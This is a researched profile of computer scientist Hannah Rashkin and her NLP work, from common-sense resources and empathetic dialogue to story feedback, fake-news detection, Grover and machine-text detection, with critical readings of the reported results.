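# Hannah Rashkin: a research career from the University of Washington to Google DeepMind

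## Education, posts and collaborators

Hannah Rashkin is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which builds systems to analyse or produce human language. She completed her doctorate under Yejin Choi at the University of Washington in June 2020, then joined Google as a research scientist. Her doctoral work dealt mostly with what text implies about people, such as a writer's unstated attitude or a feeling that a reader has to guess. At Google she turned to whether a machine's statements are supported by a source. Her best-known work there is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework for judging that support, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021).

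### The field and its terms

Rashkin's doctoral thesis, *Commonsense reasoning about social dynamics in text* (2020), gave an example of a task that was hard at the time for natural language processing (NLP) systems, which include spelling checkers, translation programs and chatbots. A virtual assistant could respond to "play me study music", but if the user said "I have a test tomorrow", most assistants could not infer that study music might still be welcome. That inference requires knowledge about students that the sentence does not state.

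Most of the systems Rashkin has built or tested since the late 2010s are based on language models. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be a fragment of a word). To write, the program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers train the model on text written by people, adjusting its internal numbers to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. With natural logarithms, this penalty is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The penalty reflects truth only as far as the training text does, so a model can learn to write fluent sentences that are false. A large language model (LLM) is the same kind of program with billions of adjustable numbers.

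In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs can give a writer useful comments on a short story. They used a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule for comparing systems, and annotation, the labels or ratings that people give to text. They made three damaged copies of each of 326 stories: one with two neighbouring sentences swapped, one with a sentence deleted, and one machine-translated into German and back ten times. With the originals, this made 1,304 stories. Eight models commented on every story under four sets of instructions, each with and without worked examples, producing 83,456 pieces of feedback.

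Because the team had put the faults in themselves, part of the scoring needed no human reader. The instructions told each model to reply with a fixed phrase if it found nothing wrong. Only a quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that handed out the phrase at random would be right about 25% of the time. The two Bloomz models did no better than that. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the eight, reached 52%. (All eight date from 2024 or earlier.)

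Because people have to judge whether a comment would improve a story, the team collected three annotations for each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The annotators' agreement depended heavily on the question. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would give. Alpha was 0.95 when the annotators sorted comments into praise and suggestions, but 0.15 when they said whether they agreed with a model's assessment that a story was perfect. Any score based on that second question therefore deserves much less trust.

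### Illinois and Washington

Rashkin studied computer science at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 2010 to 2014 and graduated with highest honours. According to the curriculum vitae she posted near the end of her doctorate, she began her first research in the winter of 2013 with Julia Hockenmaier, a professor at Illinois. Her senior thesis was on coreference across captions, which means deciding when phrases in different captions refer to the same person or thing. She also ran weekly laboratory sessions for a computer architecture course for two years.

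She moved to the University of Washington in autumn 2014, with Choi as her advisor. Choi, who is now at Stanford, had published a lexicon of connotations with other students in 2013. Rashkin's first preprint, written with Choi and Sameer Singh, continued that work and came out in June 2015. She held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation from spring 2015. Her thesis also acknowledges funding from Samsung and from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

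She received her master's degree in the spring of 2016. She was a teaching assistant for two NLP courses: an undergraduate project course in 2017 and a graduate course in 2019. Choi lists both among her own courses. Choi chaired the reading committee for Rashkin's thesis, and the other readers were Gina-Anne Levow and Noah A. Smith. In the acknowledgements, Rashkin also thanks Dan Weld as a member of her committee. Smith also co-authored two of the papers about everyday common sense.

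### Internships and the Mosaic project

Rashkin did four internships during her doctorate, and three of them led directly to a paper. The first was in the summer of 2016 at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where she worked under Svitlana Volkova on detecting events and sentiment on Twitter. She also extended connotation frames to several languages. These frames record the attitudes and effects that a verb implies about the people or things in its sentence. Her paper on the multilingual frames appeared in 2017, and Volkova co-wrote another with her that year on the language of fake news.

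In the summer and autumn of 2018 she worked with Y-Lan Boureau at Facebook AI Research, where she collected conversations about emotional situations and trained chatbots to respond to them with more empathy. A year later she went to Microsoft Research to work with Asli Celikyilmaz on PlotMachines, a model that writes a story from an outline while keeping track of the plot. These projects became two of the four research chapters in her thesis.

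Between these two, Rashkin was a part-time intern at the Allen Institute for AI, from autumn 2018 to spring 2019. The institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, is separate from Rashkin's university department, the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering, though both are named after the same Microsoft co-founder. Choi was Rashkin's advisor at the university and also led the institute's Mosaic project.

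Mosaic was an effort to give machines common sense. Earlier researchers had tried to write everyday knowledge down as formal rules or large networks of linked facts, but no one could make such a collection complete. Neural networks were an alternative, but they needed training examples that hardly existed, and on some tests they turned out to rely on stray verbal cues instead of reasoning. Mosaic's researchers therefore put much of their work into building resources for training and testing models. Rashkin describes her part as creating resources for common-sense reasoning and for inference about everyday social situations.

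University work and institute work overlapped a good deal. Rashkin co-authored ATOMIC, a collection of if-then knowledge about events, for which Choi links to a demonstration at the institute and a project page at the university. Rashkin's formal tie to Mosaic was the internship, and she remained a doctoral student during these years.

### Google Research and Google DeepMind

Rashkin's papers show only roughly when she worked at Google. She finished at the University of Washington in June 2020, and her first preprint with David Reitter, a Google researcher, came out in May 2021. That July, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) gave their address as Google Research, New York, in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. The attribution preprint of December 2021 also lists Google Research.

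Rashkin is first listed with Google DeepMind in February 2024, on a paper with Chawla and colleagues. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a chatbot does better if it plans a reply before writing it. Google had formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging its Brain team, until then part of Google Research, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014.

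Rashkin's move from Google Research to Google DeepMind was probably a change of name rather than of job. Reitter and Gaurav Singh Tomar, who were listed with her under Google Research in 2021, are listed with her under Google DeepMind in the 2024 paper, and the three were still working on the same kind of dialogue system. But none of the papers explains the change, and Rashkin may have moved between teams at some point after the merger. The journal version of the attribution article, published in *Computational Linguistics* in December 2023, does not help date the change, because the journal's submission page still lists Rashkin and her colleagues under Google Research, an affiliation that may go back to the first draft two years earlier.

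Her most recent paper, from July 2025, again lists Google DeepMind as her affiliation. Her public record consists of papers, and her Google Research profile lists some of them but has no biography.

### Co-authors

DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science, lists fifteen conference papers by Rashkin from 2016 to 2020. Choi co-wrote all of them except the empathy paper from Facebook. Maarten Sap, another of Choi's doctoral students, co-wrote seven, including two that list him and Rashkin as equal contributors. Antoine Bosselut, also a student of Choi's, co-wrote two. Sap is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Bosselut is a professor at EPFL in Lausanne.

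After 2020 Choi's name all but disappears. She and Rashkin share one later publication, the 2023 paper on BIG-bench, a very large collection of tests for language models. Several hundred people signed it, so it is poor evidence that the two were still working together. (The 2025 study of story feedback took some of its stories from that collection.)

Reitter becomes Rashkin's most frequent co-author, appearing on five of the eight conference and journal papers that DBLP lists for 2021 to 2025. Tomar is on four and Dipanjan Das on two. Reitter came to Google from Pennsylvania State University, where he led a research group, and had earlier worked on models of human cognition. On his page, he describes factuality as his most important recent subject and asks what would count as acceptable evidence of truth, which is close to the question behind Rashkin's papers from these years. Google Research's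 profile, *David Reitter*, credits him with evaluation methods that underlie generative models "across many Google products". It does not name the methods or the products, so it is hard to tell how far this includes his work with Rashkin.

The attribution article had ten authors by the time it reached the journal. AIS was joint work, although the usual shorthand "Rashkin et al." names only Rashkin. According to the article's preprint, Rashkin and Vitaly Nikolaev contributed equally and together led the study with human annotators. Rashkin also worked on the modelling experiments, while Nikolaev and Das led the development of the conceptual framework.

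Since 2024 she has also written with Elizabeth Clark, Fantine Huot and Mirella Lapata, all at Google DeepMind, and the subject of her work has shifted towards helping people read and write. In *Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts*, Asthana, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators what made 900 definitions from Wikipedia difficult. For 52% of the definitions they had trouble with, the annotators identified specific concepts they did not know. The team then had language models rewrite definitions to simplify one hard concept, and human judges preferred versions that explained the concept to versions that replaced it with an easier phrase. The same four Google researchers wrote the story-feedback paper a year later.

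Some of her ties to Washington lasted. Clark had written papers with Choi before writing any with Rashkin. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, whom Rashkin thanks in her thesis for advice on projects, wrote a 2022 paper with her and Reitter about rewriting a user's question so that a search engine can handle it. Choi's page lists Nouha Dziri, the first author of a chatbot benchmark that Rashkin and Reitter helped build, as a former postdoctoral researcher.

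Rashkin's position in the author lists of these papers has also changed. She is second author on the planning study, which Kushal Chawla did as an intern at Google, and on the study of definitions, which Sumit Asthana did as a student researcher there.

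## Research on implied meaning, feelings and stories

Rashkin's doctoral thesis is about social common sense, the everyday knowledge of why people act as they do and how they and others will feel about it. Someone who reads that a band instructor threw his chair can guess that the players are afraid, even if the text doesn't say so. Rashkin argued that the language models of the time were bad at this partly because writers usually leave out what everyone takes for granted. She cited an earlier count in which murder appeared almost five times as often as breathing in a large collection of text, so a program that learns only from text learns a skewed version of ordinary life.

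Training examples were scarce here, as they were for Mosaic, and existing tests of common sense mixed social questions with physical and factual ones. Much of the thesis therefore consists of new datasets and first attempts at training models on them. In nearly all of these projects, a question about feelings can have several reasonable answers, so scoring a model against a single correct answer works badly. Rashkin therefore relied on human judges where she could.

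### Connotation frames

Rashkin, Singh and Choi published connotation frames in 2016. A frame covers the two parties to a verb: the agent, who acts, and the theme, which undergoes the action. For "x violated y", the frame in the thesis looks like this:

| What the verb implies | Agent (x) | Theme (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's attitude | negative | positive |
| Effect of the event | neutral | negative |
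| Value | unclear | positive |
| Mental state afterwards | neutral | negative |

A ninth entry records the attitude between the two parties, which the team assumed to be mutual. Here it is negative. Most readers will infer that x is a villain and y a victim, though the sentence does not state this. They will also assume that y had some worth, since it makes little sense to violate something worthless. Other verbs imply different sympathies; in "x suffered y", the writer sympathizes with x.

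To build a lexicon of such frames, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a pilot, workers had trouble judging a verb on its own, so the team put each verb into five simple sentences and had three people judge each sentence. That gave 15 annotations for each of 1,000 common verbs. The team averaged these on a scale from −1 to 1 and counted averages above 0.25 as positive and those below −0.25 as negative.

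Agreement between annotators was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 52% to 80% of the time, depending on the relation. They rarely chose opposite labels, one positive and one negative, which Rashkin took to mean that they disagreed more about the strength of a connotation than its direction. That is plausible, but negative labels were scarce for most relations, so opposite labels would have been fairly rare by chance as well.

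The team then trained models to predict the frames of verbs outside the lexicon. The simpler model predicted each of the nine entries separately, using a list of 300 numbers that summarises the contexts in which a verb occurs. The other model added links between entries. If positive counts as +1 and negative as −1, one of these links is roughly

writer's attitude to agent = (writer's attitude to theme) × (agent's attitude to theme).

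For "violate" this gives (+1) × (−1) = −1, which matches the table. The model treated each link as a tendency and learned its strength from the annotations.

On the test verbs, the linked model got 68.3% of the labels right and the simpler one 67.9%, so the links added little. Copying the labels of the three most similar verbs got 63.7% right. These percentages overstate how well the models did, because some entries are nearly always positive. On the development verbs, always answering "positive" for the agent's value was right 89.3% of the time, slightly more often than the linked model. The average F1 score is a fairer measure because it gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. On the test verbs, it was 53.5 out of 100 for the linked model and 47.3 for copying.

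As a proof of concept, the team applied the predicted frames to about 70 million news articles to estimate each US party's attitudes. Democrats appeared more positive towards unions and gun control, and Republicans towards budget cuts.

### From labels to inferences about events

A connotation frame can record that someone ends up happy, but not why. In *Event2Mind* (2018), Rashkin, Sap and colleagues replaced the frames' labels with short phrases. They collected 24,716 everyday events, mostly from stories, blogs and books, and asked three annotators about each one. For "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee", the annotators gave intents such as "to wake up" and reactions such as "alert" and "refreshed", and saw no effect on anyone else.

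The team trained neural networks to produce such phrases for new events, and checked how often a network's ten best guesses included an annotator's answer. They did for 31% to 43% of intents and 37% to 44% of PersonX's reactions, depending on the network. The figure for other people's reactions was much higher, at 66% to 69%, mainly because most events involve nobody else, so "none" was often correct. Rashkin and Sap contributed equally to this paper, and her name comes first.

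*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) widened the scheme from three kinds of inference to nine. Six concern PersonX: their intent, what they needed to do beforehand, what they want next, what happens to them, how they feel and what sort of person they seem to be. For the coffee drinker, for example, ATOMIC adds that PersonX "needed to brew coffee" or "needed to buy coffee". The other three cover how other people feel, what they want and what happens to them. ATOMIC holds 877,108 of these if-then entries about 24,313 events. Human judges accepted 86.2% of a sample of the entries, but only 47.9% of the inferences that the team's best network generated for unfamiliar events. Rashkin was the sixth of nine authors.

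A collection like ATOMIC covers only the events that people put into it. In *COMET* (2019), Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues therefore used ATOMIC to train GPT, an early language model that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. Each training example consisted of an event, a relation and a result. The model was given the event and the relation and had to write the result, with the usual penalty of −log p for each word, where p is the probability the model assigned to that word. After training, it could also produce results for events that were not in ATOMIC. The system in *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) used COMET in this way, for example to obtain the precondition "pouring coffee" for "drinking coffee".

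When COMET wrote one result per question, judges accepted 77.5%, not far below the 86.2% for entries written by people. They accepted 92% of its statements about how PersonX would feel, but only 53% of those about what would happen to PersonX, compared with 84% of people's entries on that question. With ten results per question, acceptance fell to 56.5%. Without GPT's earlier training on ordinary text, the same network got 49.5%, so that training accounted for most of the improvement over ATOMIC's best network. Rashkin was the second of six authors.

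In *SocialIQA* (2019), Sap, Rashkin and colleagues turned this kind of knowledge into a test of 38,000 multiple-choice questions. Sap and Rashkin again contributed equally. Each question has three answers and belongs to one of ATOMIC's nine relations, so a question about the coffee drinker might ask why PersonX did it. *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, a 2022 survey, reprints one of the questions, which asks why Tracy accidentally pressed against Austin in a small elevator. The choices are to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator, or to get flirty with Austin. The word "accidentally" counts against the first and third.

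Wrong answers in such tests often differ in style from right ones, so a model can use style to pick the right one without understanding the question. To prevent this, the team had workers write correct answers to a different but related question and used those as wrong answers. Language models of the time scored more than 20 percentage points below people.

That gap dates from 2019 and came from models that were very small by current standards, so it should not be taken as a limit on the models of 2026. Researchers later used the test on larger models, and *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) used 1,954 of its questions to examine social reasoning in LLMs. A high score from a current model would still need careful interpretation, because the questions have been public for years and may have been in its training data.

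### Conversations about feelings

At Facebook, Rashkin extended her research on social common sense to dialogue, where a program has to respond to a feeling as well as recognise it. Rashkin, Eric Michael Smith, Margaret Li and Boureau built EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 short conversations among 810 US workers. In each conversation, one worker picked one of 32 emotion labels, such as "proud" or "afraid", and described a time when they had felt that way. They then discussed it with a second worker, who saw neither the label nor the description and had to work out the feeling from the conversation.

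The team tested two sorts of chatbot, both of which had first learned from 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. A retrieval model picks its reply from a stored list. It turns the conversation and every candidate reply into lists of numbers, and picks the candidate whose numbers give the largest product with those of the conversation. A generation model writes its reply word by word. Human raters then scored single replies from 1 to 5 for how well they showed understanding of the speaker's feelings:

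| Version | Retrieval model | Retrieval model built on BERT | Generation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Reddit, with Reddit replies for retrieval | 2.82 | 3.06 | 2.31 |
| Same model, with replies from EmpatheticDialogues | 3.45 | 3.43 | – |
| Also trained on EmpatheticDialogues | 3.76 | 3.71 | 3.25 |

BERT is a larger language model that Google released in 2018. Replies written by people scored 4.19. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1.

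Rashkin presents the dataset as a way to make chatbots more empathetic with few resources, and training on it did take little computing. The smaller retrieval model needed two and a half days on eight processors to learn from Reddit, and half an hour on one to learn from the new conversations. But about two thirds of its gain, from 2.82 to 3.45, came before any of that extra training, when the team had only replaced the list of Reddit replies it chose from with replies by workers told to be empathetic.

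The ratings are good evidence that readers found the later replies more considerate, since the differences are several times the margin of error. It is less clear whether they measure empathy separately from other qualities. Relevance scores also rose, from 3.03 to 3.76 for the smaller retrieval model, and an off-topic reply is unlikely to seem understanding. In another experiment, the team added a one-word label to the input of the BERT-based model. An emotion label raised the empathy score to 3.93, but a topic label, from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts, raised it to 4.03. If the score mainly tracked how well the model recognised emotions, the emotion label would probably have helped more.

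The raters also judged one reply at a time, in conversations about other people's feelings. Their scores can't show whether a person in distress would feel better after a longer conversation, let alone whether the program understood anything. An average can also hide bad mistakes. One version of the generation model replied "I'm glad to hear that" when a speaker mentioned that someone had come to their door with a gun.

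### Characters and plots

Stories pose a similar problem with more people to keep track of. For Story Commonsense (2018), Rashkin, Bosselut, Sap, Kevin Knight and Choi had workers record each character's motives and emotional reactions, line by line, in 15,000 very short stories. In one story, the narrator lets a cousin stay and the cousin turns out to be a slob. An annotator wrote that the narrator took him in "to have company" and later felt annoyed, though the line about the cousin being a slob does not mention the narrator.

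For a third of the stories, workers also matched these phrases to categories from psychology, including Abraham Maslow's five kinds of need and Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions. The matching cost about $4 a story, compared with $1 for the phrases alone, and was hard to do consistently, with alphas of around 0.3.

The task was hard for the models too. The best F1 scores were 35.2 for Maslow's needs, compared with 13.0 for random guessing, and 30.3 for Plutchik's emotions, compared with 17.2. Models scored higher when they were given the earlier lines about a character. They did best on physical needs such as food, and Rashkin suspected that they were relying on words about eating and cooking rather than reasoning about the character.

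PlotMachines (2020), which Rashkin wrote with Celikyilmaz, Choi and Jianfeng Gao, moved from reading stories to writing them. The user supplies an unordered list of phrases, which the program must work into a story of several paragraphs. The team made its training data by automatically extracting key phrases from film and book plots on Wikipedia, stories on Reddit and articles in the *New York Times*.

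PlotMachines writes one paragraph at a time. Before each paragraph it receives the outline, a tag for introduction, body or conclusion, and a numerical summary of the previous paragraph. It also has a memory, half of which tracks the outline while the other half tracks what the story has covered so far. Each slot in the memory changes by the rule

new = (1 − g) × old + g × update,

where g lies between 0 and 1 and the model learns how to set it. A slot with g near 0 stays almost as it was, so the program can hold on to a plot point that it has not used yet.

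The memory helped. When the team removed it, a score for word overlap with the original story fell from 22.8 to 20.5 on the Wikipedia plots. Human judges also compared PlotMachines with Grover, another language model the team had trained on the same outlines. For whole stories, they preferred PlotMachines on flow and order, but this comparison covered only 20 stories. In a larger test with 100 excerpts per model, the results were nearly even. Judges gave PlotMachines 3.39 out of 5 for staying on topic and Grover 3.29, and they found it slightly easier to put Grover's paragraphs back in order.

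### Help for readers and writers

At Google, Rashkin returned to this kind of text from the reader's or writer's perspective. The 2024 study of specialist concepts was about readers who get stuck on an unfamiliar term in a definition.

"Help Me Write a Story" (2025) tested how well language models give writers feedback. Rashkin and colleagues had two versions each of Bloomz, Gemma 2, Gemini 1.5 and GPT (3.5 and 4) comment on 1,304 stories, some intact and some that the team had damaged. Most of the comments were specific to the story, and following them would usually have improved it. The models were worse at identifying a story's most important problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.83 for suggestions that would improve the story, 0.76 for fixing its biggest problem and 0.59 for repairing the damage the team had done. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.79, 0.70 and 0.50.

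The average repair score across all eight models depended heavily on the kind of damage. It was 0.58 when repeated machine translation had garbled the wording, but only 0.37 for a missing sentence and 0.38 for two sentences in the wrong order. These last two faults disturb the sequence of events, and a reader has to follow the story to notice them. People's comments were more often about spelling, grammar and coherence, while the models tended to comment on style or suggest adding and removing material.

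The models were worst at finding the biggest problem when the instructions told them to look for a single problem. They scored 0.44 with those instructions, and 0.72 when they could write a bulleted list and had a set of possible faults to consider. Part of the difference may be that a list has more chances to include the right answer.

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) of Leibniz University Hannover used the study's human ratings to train better feedback models. They first trained three small scoring models on the 1,920 rated comments. One predicts whether a comment addresses the biggest problem, another whether it is specific to the story, and the third whether following it would improve the story. A language model then wrote eight comments on each story, and training made it more likely to write those that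 scored above the average of the eight.

Five raters with experience in writing or editing judged the results on a five-point scale. For overall constructiveness, the smaller Gemma 2 model scored 3.55 before the extra training, 3.69 after training with all three scores, and 4.01 after training with only the score for improving the story. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model by then, scored 3.19. Gemma was already ahead of Gemini before the extra training, so its rise to 4.01 is better evidence for the method than its lead over Gemini. Despite their experience, the raters' agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.31, about the same as among the workers who labelled characters' motives for Story Commonsense eight years earlier.

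## Research on unreliable and machine-written news

As a doctoral student, Rashkin also co-wrote two papers on fake news. The 2017 paper is mostly about whether an article's style resembles that of unreliable news, with one experiment on truth. The 2019 paper, on a system called Grover, is mostly about whether a machine wrote an article, although its title suggests that it is about falsehood. Machine-written text can be true, as in an accurate weather report written by a program, and false stories can be written by people, as in satire.

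### The language of unreliable news

In *Truth of Varying Shades* (2017), Rashkin, Eunsol Choi, Yejin Choi and colleagues compared about 14,000 articles from news agencies and newspapers with about 60,000 from seven unreliable websites. They sorted the sites into three types, following a list in *US News & World Report*. Satire, such as The Onion, imitates news but signals to readers that it isn't serious. Hoaxes try to make readers believe a paranoid story, while propaganda misleads them to promote a political or social cause, often by mixing true and false claims.

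The team counted words from existing lists, such as swear words and hedges, and from new lists of dramatic words that they took from Wiktionary. They then divided the average for unreliable articles by the average for trusted ones:

| Kind of word | Unreliable ÷ trusted |
|---|---|
| Swear words | 7.00 |
| "You" and related words | 6.73 |
| Modal adverbs, such as "inevitably" | 2.63 |
| "I" and related words | 2.06 |
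| Strongly subjective words | 1.51 |
| Hedges, such as "claims" | 1.19 |
| Superlatives | 1.17 |
| Words about money | 0.57 |
| Words about hearing | 0.50 |
| Numbers | 0.43 |

Satire stood out for its adverbs, and propaganda used more superlatives than the other unreliable types. The team suggested that editors at trusted outlets may cut language that sounds too personal, and that these outlets often use words about hearing because their reporters cite sources.

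The large ratios are convincing, but the small ones are less so. The team describes the ratios as based on counts per article and doesn't mention correcting for length. The average unreliable article was about a third longer than the average trusted one, which alone could produce a ratio like 1.17.

Rashkin and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda, using words and phrases of up to three words. Its F1 score was 91 out of 100 on new articles from sources in its training data, but 65 on 3,000 articles from other sources, compared with 26 for random guessing.

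This drop is not surprising, because each unreliable type in the training data came from a single site. The classifier could not distinguish the features of hoaxes in general from those of American News, the only hoax site in that data. Some of the phrases it relied on most were related to topics or datelines, such as "vaccines" and "syria" for propaganda and "on monday" for trusted news. The labels also applied to whole sites, and nobody had checked whether each article was true, so a score of 65 measures how well the classifier recognised a type of publisher.

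The experiment on truth used 4,366 quotations that journalists at PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Most were rated between these extremes, often because of a misleading phrase rather than outright invention. The team kept all of a speaker's quotations in the same part of the data so that a model couldn't do well by recognising the speaker.

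When the three upper ratings counted as true and the three lower ones as false, the best models had an F1 score of 56. Always answering "true" would score 39, and tossing a coin about 49. With all six ratings, the best score was 22, compared with about 16 for random guessing. The team concluded that stylistic cues can help determine whether a text is truthful, but these scores suggest that they help only slightly, at least for single statements.

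Style is weak evidence of falsehood because a writer can change an article's style without changing whether its claims are true. A sober news agency report can contain a false casualty figure, and a true health warning can be full of superlatives and address the reader as "you". Style is better evidence of what kind of publisher and audience an article has, which is useful for deciding which articles to check first.

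### Grover

By 2019 language models could write passable news, and a program can imitate a reputable newspaper's style even when the story is false. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover to study that threat before it became common. Rowan Zellers led the work at the University of Washington, and Rashkin was the third of seven authors.

Grover treats an article as five fields: the outlet's web domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. A user fills in some of these and the model writes the others. Given the domain of the *New York Times*, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it writes the body one token at a time until it produces a marker for the end of that field. It can then generate an author and a new headline that fits the body. During training, the team randomly split each article's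 fields into two groups so that the model learned to predict fields from many combinations of the others. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2. The training data was 120 gigabytes of news.

Workers on Mechanical Turk rated 100 articles of each kind on a scale from 1 to 3. Propaganda written by people scored 2.19 for overall trustworthiness, and Grover's versions, written from the same headlines and other details, scored 2.42. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than the real articles.

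The 2.42 means that Grover made propaganda look more respectable, but the experiment doesn't show that readers believed it more. In the reviews published by the conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer suspected that style had fooled the raters more than content. In their published reply, the team gave the wording of the question: "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?" They agreed that it emphasises style, and added that raters had found the content of human and machine propaganda equally sensible.

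The team then trained Grover and several other models to detect machine-written news, using 5,000 machine-written articles and 5,000 human-written ones, and tested them on 8,000 more. The table shows each detector's accuracy on single articles when the largest Grover wrote the machine-written ones. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Detector | Adjustable numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
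| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, medium | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover, smallest | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% |
| BERT | 110 million | 67.2% |

The paper's summary compares Grover's 92% accuracy with 73% for the best existing detectors. Much of that gap comes from size, since no rival was larger than the medium Grover. Among detectors of similar size, Grover led by about 9 points for the medium version and 4 for the smallest. Grover also needed examples from the generator it was trying to detect. With only a few articles from the largest Grover and none from a smaller one, its accuracy stayed around 50%.

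The team attributes the lead to how Grover picks words. At each step it considers only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold p. Human writers have no such limit. If each token in a human article falls within that set with probability p, the chance that all n tokens do is pⁿ. For p = 0.96 and n = 500, that is about one in 700 million. A long article with no improbable tokens is therefore suspicious, but a detector can detect this only if it ranks tokens much as the generator did. Machine-written text is still detectable without the limit, because odd word choices then accumulate as the article gets longer.

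None of this work involves checking whether a claim is true. According to the summary of its NeurIPS reviews, the paper by Zellers and colleagues risked confusing "fake text", which a computer writes, with "fake news", which is untrue. The example given was an accurate computer-written report of a basketball game. The researchers acknowledged that their detectors relied mainly on patterns in the words rather than evidence.

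In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested Grover's largest detector on three tasks, retraining it for each. In the first, it was right 95% of the time about whether a machine had added text to a newspaper article, even when the addition was a single sentence. In the second, Grover answered questions about CNN stories, and people sorted the answers into true and false. The detector classified these answers correctly 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label and 56% for going by length alone. In the third, the researchers reversed the meaning of statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or deleting "not" and "no". With two such changes per article, the detector was right 53% of the time.

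Schuster and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people's style tends to change when they lie, while a language model writes true and false sentences in the same style. Outside sources helped much more. A volunteer who could look things up reached an F1 score of 84 on the CNN answers, compared with 68 for one who could not. The comparison involved only two people and about 100 examples, but it suggests testing whether a source supports a statement, which Rashkin later worked on at Google.

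### The argument over releasing Grover

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Zellers's team was more open with Grover, publishing the smaller models at once and giving the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. In September 2019 the team let anyone download the largest model.

Zellers defended the decision in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). He thought the model's danger was limited, since its long articles were easy to detect and a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. He also argued that a serious adversary could train a similar model for about $35,000, or a better one for more, and that researchers needed the model to study attacks and build defences, especially as the best generator had turned out to be the best detector. He was less comfortable with how applicants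 were vetted, because his team had made up the rules on its own and he wanted the research community to agree on shared ones.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made the most developed objection in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argued that Grover's defenders had borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps because the software's maker can write a fix in weeks and send it to every user. No comparable fix exists for people's habit of trusting text that sounds human. A detector is a partial substitute, but platforms have to run it, and an attacker with a copy can discard every article it catches. Grover's team had found that the articles left after such filtering were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them.

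Shevlane and Dafoe also answered the point about cost, arguing that although a government may be able to build its own Grover, publication still helps groups that can run a model but couldn't have made one. Large technology companies, the most likely defenders, had plenty of researchers and needed help from publication least. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases.

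Neither side had much evidence about actual misuse. Zellers was probably right that Grover itself could do little damage, and much of the objection is about the general rule rather than this one model. His claim that defenders need the generator to recognise its output was weaker. It fitted the results of 2019, but results from later detectors don't support it.

### Detecting machine-written text since 2025

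Grover and the detectors it beat are now of historical interest. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could detect machine-written text when given only the text and instructions, with no examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for the job. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram. The machine-written texts came from many different models, and the team saw little sign that a detector favours its own writing.

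People can also recognize machine-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that the majority vote of five frequent ChatGPT users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero each caught all 200 machine-written texts in a test that included news.

Other detectors are much less dependable. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that many of them learn the stylistic quirks of a particular dataset, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that they will work on new material. Rashkin's 2017 classifier had the same problem with unfamiliar websites. Even the best detectors have difficulty with mixed authorship. The six leading models that Desai and colleagues tested labelled prose correctly 77% to 81% of the time when a model had written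 up or polished a person's ideas. Some of those edits changed only about 2% of the words, and it is debatable whether such a text should be called "machine-written".

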